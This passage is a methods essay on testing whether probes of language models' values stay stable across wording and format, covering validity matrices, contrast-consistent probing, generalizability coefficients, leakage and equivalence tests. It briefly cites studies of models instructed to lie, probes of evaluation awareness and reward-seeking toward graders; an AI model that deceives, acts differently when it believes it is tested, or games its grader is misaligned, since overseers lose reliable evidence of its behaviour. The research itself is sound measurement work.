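A direction that detects the truth more accurately can have less effect on a model's answers when used for steering. In one experiment, Jayabahu instructed Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals about the secret bit. On trials where the bit was 1, steering along the direction that best detected the truth moved the share of truthful answers only between 0.365 and 0.524. Steering along a direction that was much worse at detecting the truth moved it between 0.161 and 0.929.

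### Two values in three formats

Psychologists have a similar problem, since no independent record shows how honest or courageous a person is. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. They defined reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between very different ways. By these definitions, a paraphrase test for a value probe mostly measures reliability, while changing the answer format is a better test of validity.

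The correlations have to be calculated across many cases, but one model in its default state gives only one score per value in each format. A researcher could use many models, or one model playing many personas. The table shows made-up correlations between a probe's readouts across 75 personas. The correlations in bold are between readouts of the same value in different formats.

| | Candour, rating | Loyalty, rating | Candour, choice | Loyalty, choice | Candour, free answer |
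|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, rating | 0.55 | | | | |
| Candour, choice | **0.65** | 0.25 | | | |
| Loyalty, choice | 0.22 | **0.60** | 0.50 | | |
| Candour, free answer | **0.45** | 0.20 | **0.48** | 0.18 | |
| Loyalty, free answer | 0.15 | **0.40** | 0.20 | **0.42** | 0.38 |

Campbell and Fiske's first requirement is that the bold numbers be clearly above zero, and they are. Each must also be higher than the correlations between different values in different formats, which reach only 0.25 in the table.

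The third requirement, which is harder to meet, is that the same value in two formats should correlate more than two different values in one format. Ratings and choices pass, because the same-value correlations between them (0.65 and 0.60) are both higher than the different-value correlations within a format (0.55 and 0.50). Free answers fail, because candour in ratings correlates at 0.45 with candour in free answers but at 0.55 with loyalty in ratings. The readouts from ratings may partly reflect an effect of the format, such as a tendency to give high numbers.

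Finally, the relationships between values should be similar across formats. Two values have only one relationship to compare, so a real study would need more than two.

Measures of people often fail these tests. Campbell and Fiske describe a study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A researcher who looked only at the ratings might have concluded that polite children are honest.

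*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three requirements to language models playing personas, measuring six personality traits by three methods. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first requirement, 79% the second and 71% the third, and 68% met all three. These results are much better than those of many human studies that Campbell and Fiske reviewed. But the tests used the models' answers, not probes, and a model following a persona description may be more consistent than one expressing its own values.

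Agreement between methods is less informative if the methods share a source of error, as in STONIC, where ratings and choices relied on the same value scorer. Similarly, a probe trained on a model's ratings isn't independent of those ratings. Campbell and Fiske point out that shared error raises all the correlations between two methods, including those between different traits. Researchers should therefore look at how far the same-trait correlations (in bold) exceed the others, as well as how high they are.

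The table can expose a general agreement axis like the one Lu and colleagues found. Such an axis might give stable readouts in every format, but it would give similar readouts for candour and loyalty, so it would fail the second and third requirements. The table can't solve the aliasing problem, because a probe that detected how much candour and how much loyalty each persona is expected to show could meet every requirement.

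### Statements and their opposites

Another approach needs no labels at all and looks for a direction that treats opposites consistently. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method originally designed for truth, presents each statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe gives each version a score between 0 and 1, here p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

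The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that consistency can't single out truth. For example, the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is also 1. When they trained CCS probes on pairs of statements and their negations in LLaMA 30B, the probes met the consistency conditions well but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the probe's average score was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one, so it had mainly learned to detect negation.

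In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) extended the method to pairs of harmful and safe statements. One pair is "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In other pairs, the statements differ only by the word "not". Adding "Yes" and "No" gives four scores: s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement, and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. The researchers combine them into two measures:

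Polar Consistency = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Contradiction Index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Polar Consistency is near zero when agreement with one statement is matched by equally strong rejection of the other, and negative when "Yes" and "No" point to different preferences. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. For example, if s⁺ = 0.92, s⁻ = 0.08, h⁺ = 0.11 and h⁻ = 0.89, Polar Consistency is 0.001 and the Contradiction Index is 0.17.

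Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. On the larger ones, the two measures differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 on average between pairs built with "not" and a mixed set that included reworded pairs. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the measures by 0.274 and 0.322. The control works well because "not" appeared in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, so a probe couldn't separate them by detecting the word alone. It would need information about how "not" changes the rest of the sentence.

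But a probe that consistently prefers harmful statements does almost as well on both measures. Scores of 0.14, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.09 give a Polar Consistency of 0.003 and a Contradiction Index of 0.20. CCS can't determine which end of its scale means agreement either, because swapping every score p for 1 − p leaves a consistent probe's training loss unchanged. A researcher has to use labels to decide, which brings back the original problem.

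The probes were also only modestly consistent. A probe that scored every statement 0.5 would have a Contradiction Index of 0.5. In the larger models, layers that separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy had a median index of 0.41, the same as a probe that scored one statement 0.71 and its opposite 0.29.

A model can separate harmful from safe statements without favouring either. The models included a "guard" version of Llama 3. Guard models are built to flag harmful text, so they need to recognise harm whatever they favour.

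### Standards for beliefs, applied to values

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model counts as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | For beliefs | For values |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readouts are mostly true where the model should know the answer | Has no direct equivalent |
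| Coherence | Readouts fit together logically and survive rephrasing | Applies, with different rules |
| Uniformity | The same decoding method works across subjects | Applies, at least within one persona |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Applies, and may be easier to test |

Herrmann and Levinstein relate accuracy to a principle from philosophy. An interpreter of an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. A researcher could similarly assume that a model favours warning a patient about a deadly allergy. But an assistant is also expected to give that answer in such obvious cases, so they can't separate the model's values from what is expected of an assistant.

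Coherence includes giving the same readout for sentences with the same meaning, so invariance is only part of one of the four standards. The rest of coherence needs adapting for values, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, but the values of an outcome and its negation needn't add up to any fixed number. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, those two values, weighted by their probabilities, average out to a neutral value. If the neutral value is 0, and an outcome has a probability of 80% and a value of 1, its negation has a value of −4. A probe that measures how much a model favours outcomes should therefore give an outcome and its negation readouts on opposite sides of neutral, but not necessarily at equal distances from it. Sadiekh and colleagues' measures require equal distances, which suits probes of agreement with statements better.

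Uniformity matters because people want to use probes on questions they haven't tested. If honesty about medicine and honesty about money had unrelated directions, a probe trained on one would not work on the other. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement and accept that a model could track the truth piecemeal. A model could also represent its values piecemeal.

Whether a model uses a representation may be easier to test for values than for beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that an honest model can use a true belief to tell the truth and a deceptive model can use it to mislead, so the belief's effect on the output depends on the model's aims. A preference for an option has a more predictable effect, because strengthening it should make the model choose that option more often.

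They favour looking inside models partly because behaviour offered little evidence. Researchers can't pay a model to report its beliefs honestly, and the models of the time did little except produce text. The second reason is weaker now that models carry out long coding tasks, like some of those in Højmark and colleagues' tests, where a model's actions can show what it favours.

### Three views of what a probe could find

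The model in the earlier example agrees, when asked for a rating, that a doctor should tell a patient a painful truth, but picks the opposing option in an A/B choice. If the probe's readout is 1.4 both times, whether the probe has succeeded depends on what we mean by "real values".

If a model has a stable value underlying its answers, a probe may have detected it even where the output didn't show it. Yu and colleagues offer some support for this. Their directions for moral concerns, built from short scenarios, also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with those concerns, and much of this structure was already present before chat training. They argue that models have an organised understanding of morality and don't merely imitate moral language. Zhang and colleagues found that steering changed a model's concrete decisions but not its judgments of abstract descriptions, and they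 suggest that abstract values act as "stable anchors". A simpler explanation is that a passage defining curiosity is so clearly about curiosity that steering has little room to change the judgment. Concrete events left more room, because the researchers analysed only those where the model wasn't already close to certain.

Both studies are about concepts, and a stable concept doesn't imply a stable preference. People can mean the same thing by "loyalty" at home and at work but care about it more at home. A probe would provide stronger evidence if it still recovered the original preference after a change of format altered the model's answer, and if it also predicted what the model did in other situations. Jang and colleagues found the first of these for judgments of correctness, but nobody has shown both for values.

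If preferences belong to a persona or context, the verdict on a probe depends on whether the A/B format changed which persona was speaking. Gilg and colleagues' steering results fit this view. In open-ended conversations, steering along the same direction seemed to make the evil persona more evil and the contrarian persona more contrarian, but it didn't make the ordinary Assistant measurably more evil. The direction therefore seems to represent what the current character considers good. Gilg and colleagues also suggest that personas are more plausible candidates than models for having interests of their own.

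Levinstein and Herrmann's point about context also supports this view. Every prompt gives a model some context, even a prompt without instructions, so no prompt can reveal what the model really thinks outside any context. But something must determine which persona a model adopts, and it could be stable even if the personas' preferences differ. A probe trained on one persona's preferences would probably not detect it.

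On the third view, a model's values are just its dispositions, meaning how it would choose in different circumstances. Decision theorists have long derived people's beliefs and desires from their choices without looking inside their heads. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking similarly, as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, whether or not its written reasoning mentions a grader.

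On this view, the model favours telling the truth when it rates the options and waiting when it chooses between A and B, and neither answer is more real than the other. A probe that reads 1.4 in both formats is wrong about the A/B choices, however stable it is. Probes could still be useful, because they might predict choices in untested situations. But a good probe's readout would have to change whenever the format changed the choice.

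## Statistical controls for a claim of stability

A researcher who calls a probe stable has tested it with only a few of the wordings that people might use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much this limitation matters for probes of evaluation awareness.

### Thirty-six versions of one probe

Researchers usually build these probes as a difference of means between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use. The method doesn't specify how to word either kind of prompt. Noël wrote six evaluation framings, including one in which human supervisors are watching the session, and six ordinary-use framings, including one in which an agent is partway through a user's job. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing gave 36 probe directions. All the framings surrounded the same tasks, so the directions could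 differ only because of the framing.

Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. These figures come from ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

The contrast would probably be smaller for a value probe. In Noël's design the two classes differ in their framing, and the tasks cancel out in the subtraction. This leaves little more than the difference between two fixed texts, so a single task was enough to recover almost the same direction (0.9925). A value probe normally uses the same framing for the statements a model endorses and those it rejects, so the framing's direct effect cancels out instead.

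Noël then applied each direction to 400 other prompts, some from a test and some from ordinary use. The score was the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. On four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the framings. With the supervisor framing held fixed, the correlation was +0.94 when the other framing described an agent, −0.02 when it described an app, and −0.82 when it described a private chat. Two earlier studies found opposite trends, and both results fall within this range.

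A range this wide is not surprising with only four models. If the scores were normally distributed noise, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely, and 36 independent draws would typically include values near −0.95 and +0.95. Noël therefore calculated each trend separately on two halves of the 400 prompts. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a correction for halving the data, so the trends aren't just noise from the choice of prompts. But both halves used the same four models, so a framing that happened to suit one of them would produce a repeatable trend unrelated to size.

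### Four models and two replications

Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores. Most of the rest came from models responding differently to different framings. But with only four models, the estimate of how much models differ is very imprecise. Even in the simplest case, a 95% confidence interval for a variance calculated from four values runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it.

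Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families. The last column gives the generalizability coefficient (explained below) for a single pair of framings.

| Models | Number | Correlation of score with size | Variance due to model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| Qwen3, thinking template | 6 | −0.654 to +0.977 | 2.3% | 0.053 |
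| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 13.1% | 0.263 |

In every family, the trend could be upward or downward, and the model accounted for a small share of the variance. But that share was 16 times larger for OLMo-2 than for Qwen2.5, so 0.8% is not a general figure for probes. The share can also be much larger for other measurements. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 41% of the variance in the originality of models' answers to the model and 36% to the prompt.

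Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published description of the method but differed in choices such as which layers to include and whether to count tokens that contain only spaces. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

### Wordings as a random factor

Generalising from a few hand-picked wordings is an example of what the psychologist Herbert Clark (1973) called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies this idea to claims about what GPT-4 can do.

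Suppose a probe's readouts for candour average 0.2 higher in model A than in model B, over 1,000 statements in one wording. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1 across statements, its standard error is 0.03, and the gap looks highly significant. But if the gap also varies from one wording to another with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error for a claim about wordings in general is 0.30. That is larger than the gap itself, and testing more statements in the same wording would barely reduce it.

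Forster and Dickinson simulated language experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that tests which ignore one source of variation can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more. Confidence intervals can also leave out a source of variation. The intervals in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, are computed by resampling its 225 scenarios, and the paper states that they do not include variation in the prompt.

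The remedy is a model with crossed random effects, which treats both statements and wordings as random samples in one analysis. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a few lines of code for such a model. Running one test across statements and another across wordings is not a full substitute. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that this kind of shortcut, common in research on language, doesn't keep false positives at the intended rate.

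The sample should include more than paraphrases of the statement. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models playing different personas. In most of the models, rewording the instruction or changing the option symbols changed the answers more than paraphrasing the item did. They studied answers rather than probe outputs, but a probe that reads after the instruction could be affected in the same way.

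Wordings count as a random sample only if they all measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to have the same task, content, answer format and scoring. By that standard, a rating and an A/B choice are separate conditions, and each needs its own result. Noël's framings might not fully meet the standard either. A leaderboard and a safety test are both evaluations, but a model could reasonably respond to them differently, so some of the variance between framings may reflect real differences in meaning.

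### The generalizability coefficient

The generalizability coefficient estimates how well a set of scores would hold up with new wordings and new items. For scores averaged over k wordings and n items, it is

m / (m + mw/k + mi/n + res/(kn))

Here m is the variance between models, mw and mi are the variances from models responding differently to different wordings and to different items, and res is the remaining variance. A coefficient of 1 means the scores reflect only real differences between models, and 0 means they reflect none.

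The table shows an invented example with m = 1, mw = 4, mi = 0.5 and res = 2.

| Wordings | Items | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 4 + 0.5 + 2) | 0.13 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 4 + 0.005 + 0.02) | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2) | 0.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.005 + 0.002) | 0.71 |

Using ten wordings helps much more than using 100 items, because most of the error comes from the wording. Reaching 0.80, a common target, would take 17 wordings with 100 items each.

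Noël's main estimate for Qwen2.5 was 0.018, from a slightly different calculation than the one in the earlier table. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited framings to 0.541, still short of 0.80. About nine framings would be enough if the models really differed as much as their published scores suggest, and the OLMo-2 results imply ten. A value probe could need more or fewer, so a researcher has to estimate the variances in a pilot study.

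The analysis also has to account for how the wordings were built. Noël's 36 pairs came from only 12 framings, and treating them as 36 independent wordings raised the coefficient for the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

Researchers who study values often want to compare statements within one model. For this comparison, m is the variance between statements, and mw is the variance that arises when rewording shifts the readouts of different statements by different amounts. A shift that affects every statement equally doesn't lower this coefficient, so it would be 1 in the earlier example, where rewording lowered all three readouts by 0.8. A second coefficient, Φ, counts such shifts as error and would be 0.83. Φ is the right coefficient for a probe that sets off an alarm when its readout reaches a fixed value.

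### Keeping paraphrases together

Having versions of the same statement in both the training set and the test set can greatly inflate a probe's score. Kirin initially reported that a linear probe identified the human-preferred reply 84.5% of the time, but the test set contained mirror images of training examples. Accuracy was 61.5% when each pair of replies stayed entirely within one set.

Leakage can also lower a score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the two items in each pair were nearly identical but had opposite labels. Accuracy was 0.244 with a random split and 0.56 with a split that kept pairs together. A set of value statements usually contains both paraphrases, which share a label, and reversals, which have the opposite one. The two kinds of leakage could partly cancel out and leave a score that looks normal.

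Sometimes the choice of split makes little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports AUROCs within 0.003 of each other for the two kinds of split, using an almost perfect probe. But the only way to find out whether it matters is to run the grouped split, which takes no extra work.

### Shuffled labels

A probe with thousands of weights can also memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about the language model than the linear probe's.

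In a common test of rewording, the researcher trains a probe on the original statements and applies it to paraphrases of them. To see how much memorisation contributes to the result, the researcher can give each statement a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and test it on the paraphrases, which keep the labels of their originals. If the real probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and the random-label probe 0.85, the real probe's score may come mostly from memorisation of the statements.

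A probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5 on new statements. In *The Model's Tell* (2026), which used probes to detect attempts to extract hidden prompts, this control scored between 0.500 and 0.523. A clearly higher score would point to a leak or some other error in the evaluation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a large gap between real and random labels as a sign that the model encodes the property. I think this is too strong, because shuffling the labels also breaks any link they have to layout or topic. Before paired training, Devbunova's probe detected little besides layout, yet it would have passed this test easily.

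Shuffling labels only within each topic or layout is a better control, because the control probe can then still learn which topics the model tends to favour. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly shuffles labels only among activations from the same step of a model's reasoning, to test probes that predict whether those activations will help the model solve a task. The real probes still had AUROCs 0.284 and 0.263 higher on average than the control probes in the two models tested.

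Researchers also dispute what the original control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels can create a trivial task that is unlike real language and that a pure memoriser would solve best. The gap between the scores on real and random labels is therefore useful as a warning, but its size is hard to interpret.

### Directions without content

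A difference of means has no weights to fit, so memorisation is less of a concern. But even a meaningless direction can separate two groups of prompts if the groups differ in many ways. Noël measured this on another researcher's published prompts by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. This removes any information about evaluation from the direction while keeping the prompts and the calculation the same.

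In eight comparisons, the meaningless directions scored 70% to 116% as high as the published ones. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.148 with one prompt format and 0.206 with another. There was no record of which format was used for the published score, so the published direction was either clearly better than the meaningless ones or about the same, depending on the format.

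A score can also be reliable and still fail this test. When Noël measured each model's score relative to the meaningless directions, the generalizability coefficient rose from 0.123 to 0.484. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models did worse than the control on average, so the more reliable scores partly measured how far these models fell short of it.

### A baseline that sees only words

A bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order, separated the test questions from the ordinary requests in Noël's 400 scoring prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. It used 725 word-count features and no activations. Words like "choice" and "would" marked the test questions, while "write" and "message" marked the ordinary requests. The classifier was trained on these labels and the probe wasn't, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But any activation direction related to the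 prompts' format or source would also separate the two groups well.

The gap between probe and baseline is often small. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier based on words and word pairs detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.952 and 0.926 for probes on two models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that one probe did better than always guessing the more common label, but that this advantage largely disappeared when the probe was compared with a baseline using simple features of the prompt.

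Items with misleading words are a better test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes for the capabilities that a request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 94% accurate and the bag-of-words baseline was 83% accurate. On requests with misleading words, accuracy fell to 60% for the probe and 39% for the baseline. The probe's lead shows that it used information beyond the individual words, but it still lost about a third of its accuracy.

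The baseline can also test whether the paraphrases differ enough from the original statements to support a claim about rewording. If a bag-of-words classifier trained on the original statements works just as well on the paraphrases, the rewording was probably too mild, and a probe's success on them is weak evidence of stability.

### Choosing the layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best score, which may be partly due to luck. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured how high the best score can get by chance, using probes trained to tell 42 famous names from 42 invented ones. Brzezinka shuffled the labels 1,000 times, retrained the probes at every layer each time and kept the best AUROC, counting a reversed ranking as equally good. The 95th percentile of these scores was between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the model. In theory,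 it would be about 0.62 for a single layer chosen in advance.

The real probes scored at least 0.99, far above this level. When Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and scored the probe on the other half, the average was still 0.977 or higher. But a value probe's AUROC of 0.70 on a dataset of this size might not reflect any real signal.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the general rule that shuffled data must go through every step of the analysis, including selection. This matters more with cross-validation. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that cross-validation widens the spread of chance scores, so standard formulas give too many false positives.

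Selection can bias a claim of stability in either direction. If a researcher picks the layer with the best score on the original wording, some of that score is luck that won't carry over to other wordings, so the probe will seem less stable than it is. Picking a new best layer for each wording can hide a real drop in the score. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a model represents demographic identity, avoids both problems by choosing among 1,089 locations in the model using three prompt templates and reporting the score on a fourth. *Excess Separability* (2026) instead defines a single summary score in advance.

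A change in the best layer is weak evidence that a representation has moved. When Noël resampled the scoring items, the best layer typically shifted across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%.

### Counting statements instead of readouts

Twenty paraphrases of each of 50 statements give 1,000 readouts. If readouts for the same statement correlate at 0.8, the full set is equivalent to about 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.8), or 62, independent readouts. A confidence interval that ignores the correlation will be about four times too narrow.

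The usual solution is to resample whole statements, with all their paraphrases, and recalculate the result each time. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples questions instead of individual answers. The effective sample can be very small. *Readable, Faithful, Used* has 240 items in each causal experiment, but they come from only 12 pairs of personas, so it calculates p-values from the pairs.

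Resampling statements is enough if each statement has its own paraphrases. If all the statements share the same ten framings, the framings are a second sample, and the analysis has to account for variation among them too. With only ten framings, it also makes sense to report the result for each one.

### The limit set by noisy labels

Random error in the labels limits how well a probe can agree with them. The labels' reliability is the correlation between two independent sets of labels for the same statements. If the probe's readouts have no random error, their correlation with the labels should be at most the square root of this reliability. In the earlier report on Gilg's project, utilities from separate runs correlated at 0.94, which gives a limit of 0.97. For yes-or-no labels, if 10% are wrong at random and the classes are equal in size, even a perfect probe will have an AUROC of only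 0.90.

This limit can make a stable probe look unstable. Suppose its readouts correlate at 0.80 with a model's ratings but only at 0.60 with scores from its free answers. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.90 and the free-answer scores 0.50, the limits are 0.95 and 0.71. The probe reaches about 85% of the limit in both formats, so noisier labels could explain the whole drop.

The reliability estimate depends on how the researcher repeats the measurement. A model that always picks its most likely answer will have a reliability of 1 if it gets the same question twice, however much its answer depends on the wording. Rewording the question gives a more realistic figure, but one that counts any real change of preference as error.

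### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose a researcher rewords ten statements and the readouts rise by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A standard test gives p = 0.15, so the researcher reports no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.73. If the margin for stability is 0.2, the data are compatible with a shift more than three times as large. Treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of stability also favors small studies, because they are less likely to detect a difference.

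*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing instead. The researcher sets a margin, the smallest shift that would matter, and then tests two hypotheses, that the true shift is above the margin and that it is below the negative of the margin. Rejecting both supports the claim that the shift is too small to matter. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between the negative and positive margins.

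Suppose the margin is 0.2 and a researcher rewords 100 statements. The readouts rise by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error is 0.05. The 90% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18, which is within the margin, so the average readout counts as stable. An ordinary test on the same data gives p = 0.048, a significant difference. The two results are compatible because the rewording probably does shift the average readout, but by less than the margin.

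This shows only that the average is stable, and increases and decreases in individual readouts largely cancel out in the average. If the individual shifts are normally distributed, just 30% of the statements stay within 0.2 of their original readouts. A claim about single readouts therefore needs a separate test. If 95 of 100 statements stayed within the margin, the researcher could say with 95% confidence that at least about 90% of similar statements would too.

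*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that supporting a claim of "no difference" with an equivalence test requires a large enough sample. In the example, the test would need about 55 statements to have an 80% chance of passing if rewording had no average effect, and about 155 if the true shift were 0.1.

### Setting the margin

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases the margin on the smallest effect that would matter. For a value probe, that could be the smallest shift that would trigger a false alarm or reverse the order of two values the researcher wants to rank. A readout has no natural unit, but the margin can be compared with the shift that near misses cause. If that shift is 1.5, as in the earlier example, a margin of 0.2 is about 13% of it.

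Near misses are also a positive control, because one that changes the model's preference should fail the equivalence test. If it passes, either the probe is insensitive or the margin is too wide. For example, in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a study of language model design, all ten pairs of similar designs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.03, while a different design, included as a check, did not. With a margin of 0.05, the different design would have passed too.

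Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results. Noël reports that an early version of the analysis required the trends to agree in direction in 75% of cases, but they agreed in only 70%. Changing both the threshold and the cases it applied to reversed the conclusion on the same data. Noël went back to a threshold from the original plan. Chetvergov and colleagues likewise set STONIC's reporting criteria before looking at any answers.

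Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for an AUROC. In the example with 100 statements, that margin would be 0.18. Readers can then decide whether a shift of that size matters.

If a researcher claims that a probe is stable in all five formats, the probe has to pass the test in each one, and testing each at the 5% level is strict enough. A researcher who reports only the formats where the probe passed would have to correct for multiple tests.

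### A protocol for a stability claim

1. Before collecting results, write down what should stay the same (single readouts, a ranking or an average), under which changes, and within what margin. Fix the token, the chat template, the software settings and the rule for choosing a layer.
2. Run a pilot to estimate how much readouts vary with the wording, and use it to choose the number of wordings and statements. Have people check that the paraphrases keep their meaning.
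3. Put all versions of a statement on the same side of the split. Keep some wordings and at least one answer format out of training, and choose the layer using training data only.
4. Test the frozen probe on the held-out statements in their original wording, then on the new versions. Compare it there with a refit probe.
5. Put shuffled labels, meaningless directions and a bag-of-words baseline through the same steps, and stop if the probe doesn't clearly beat them.
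6. Collect the model's own answers to every version and estimate their reliability. Analyse separately the statements on which the answers change.
7. Run the equivalence test, with intervals that account for both statements and wordings, and check that near misses fail it.
8. Report the result for every wording and format, including failures, along with the smallest margin the data support and the share of statements that stayed within the preset one. Limit the claim to the models and kinds of change tested.
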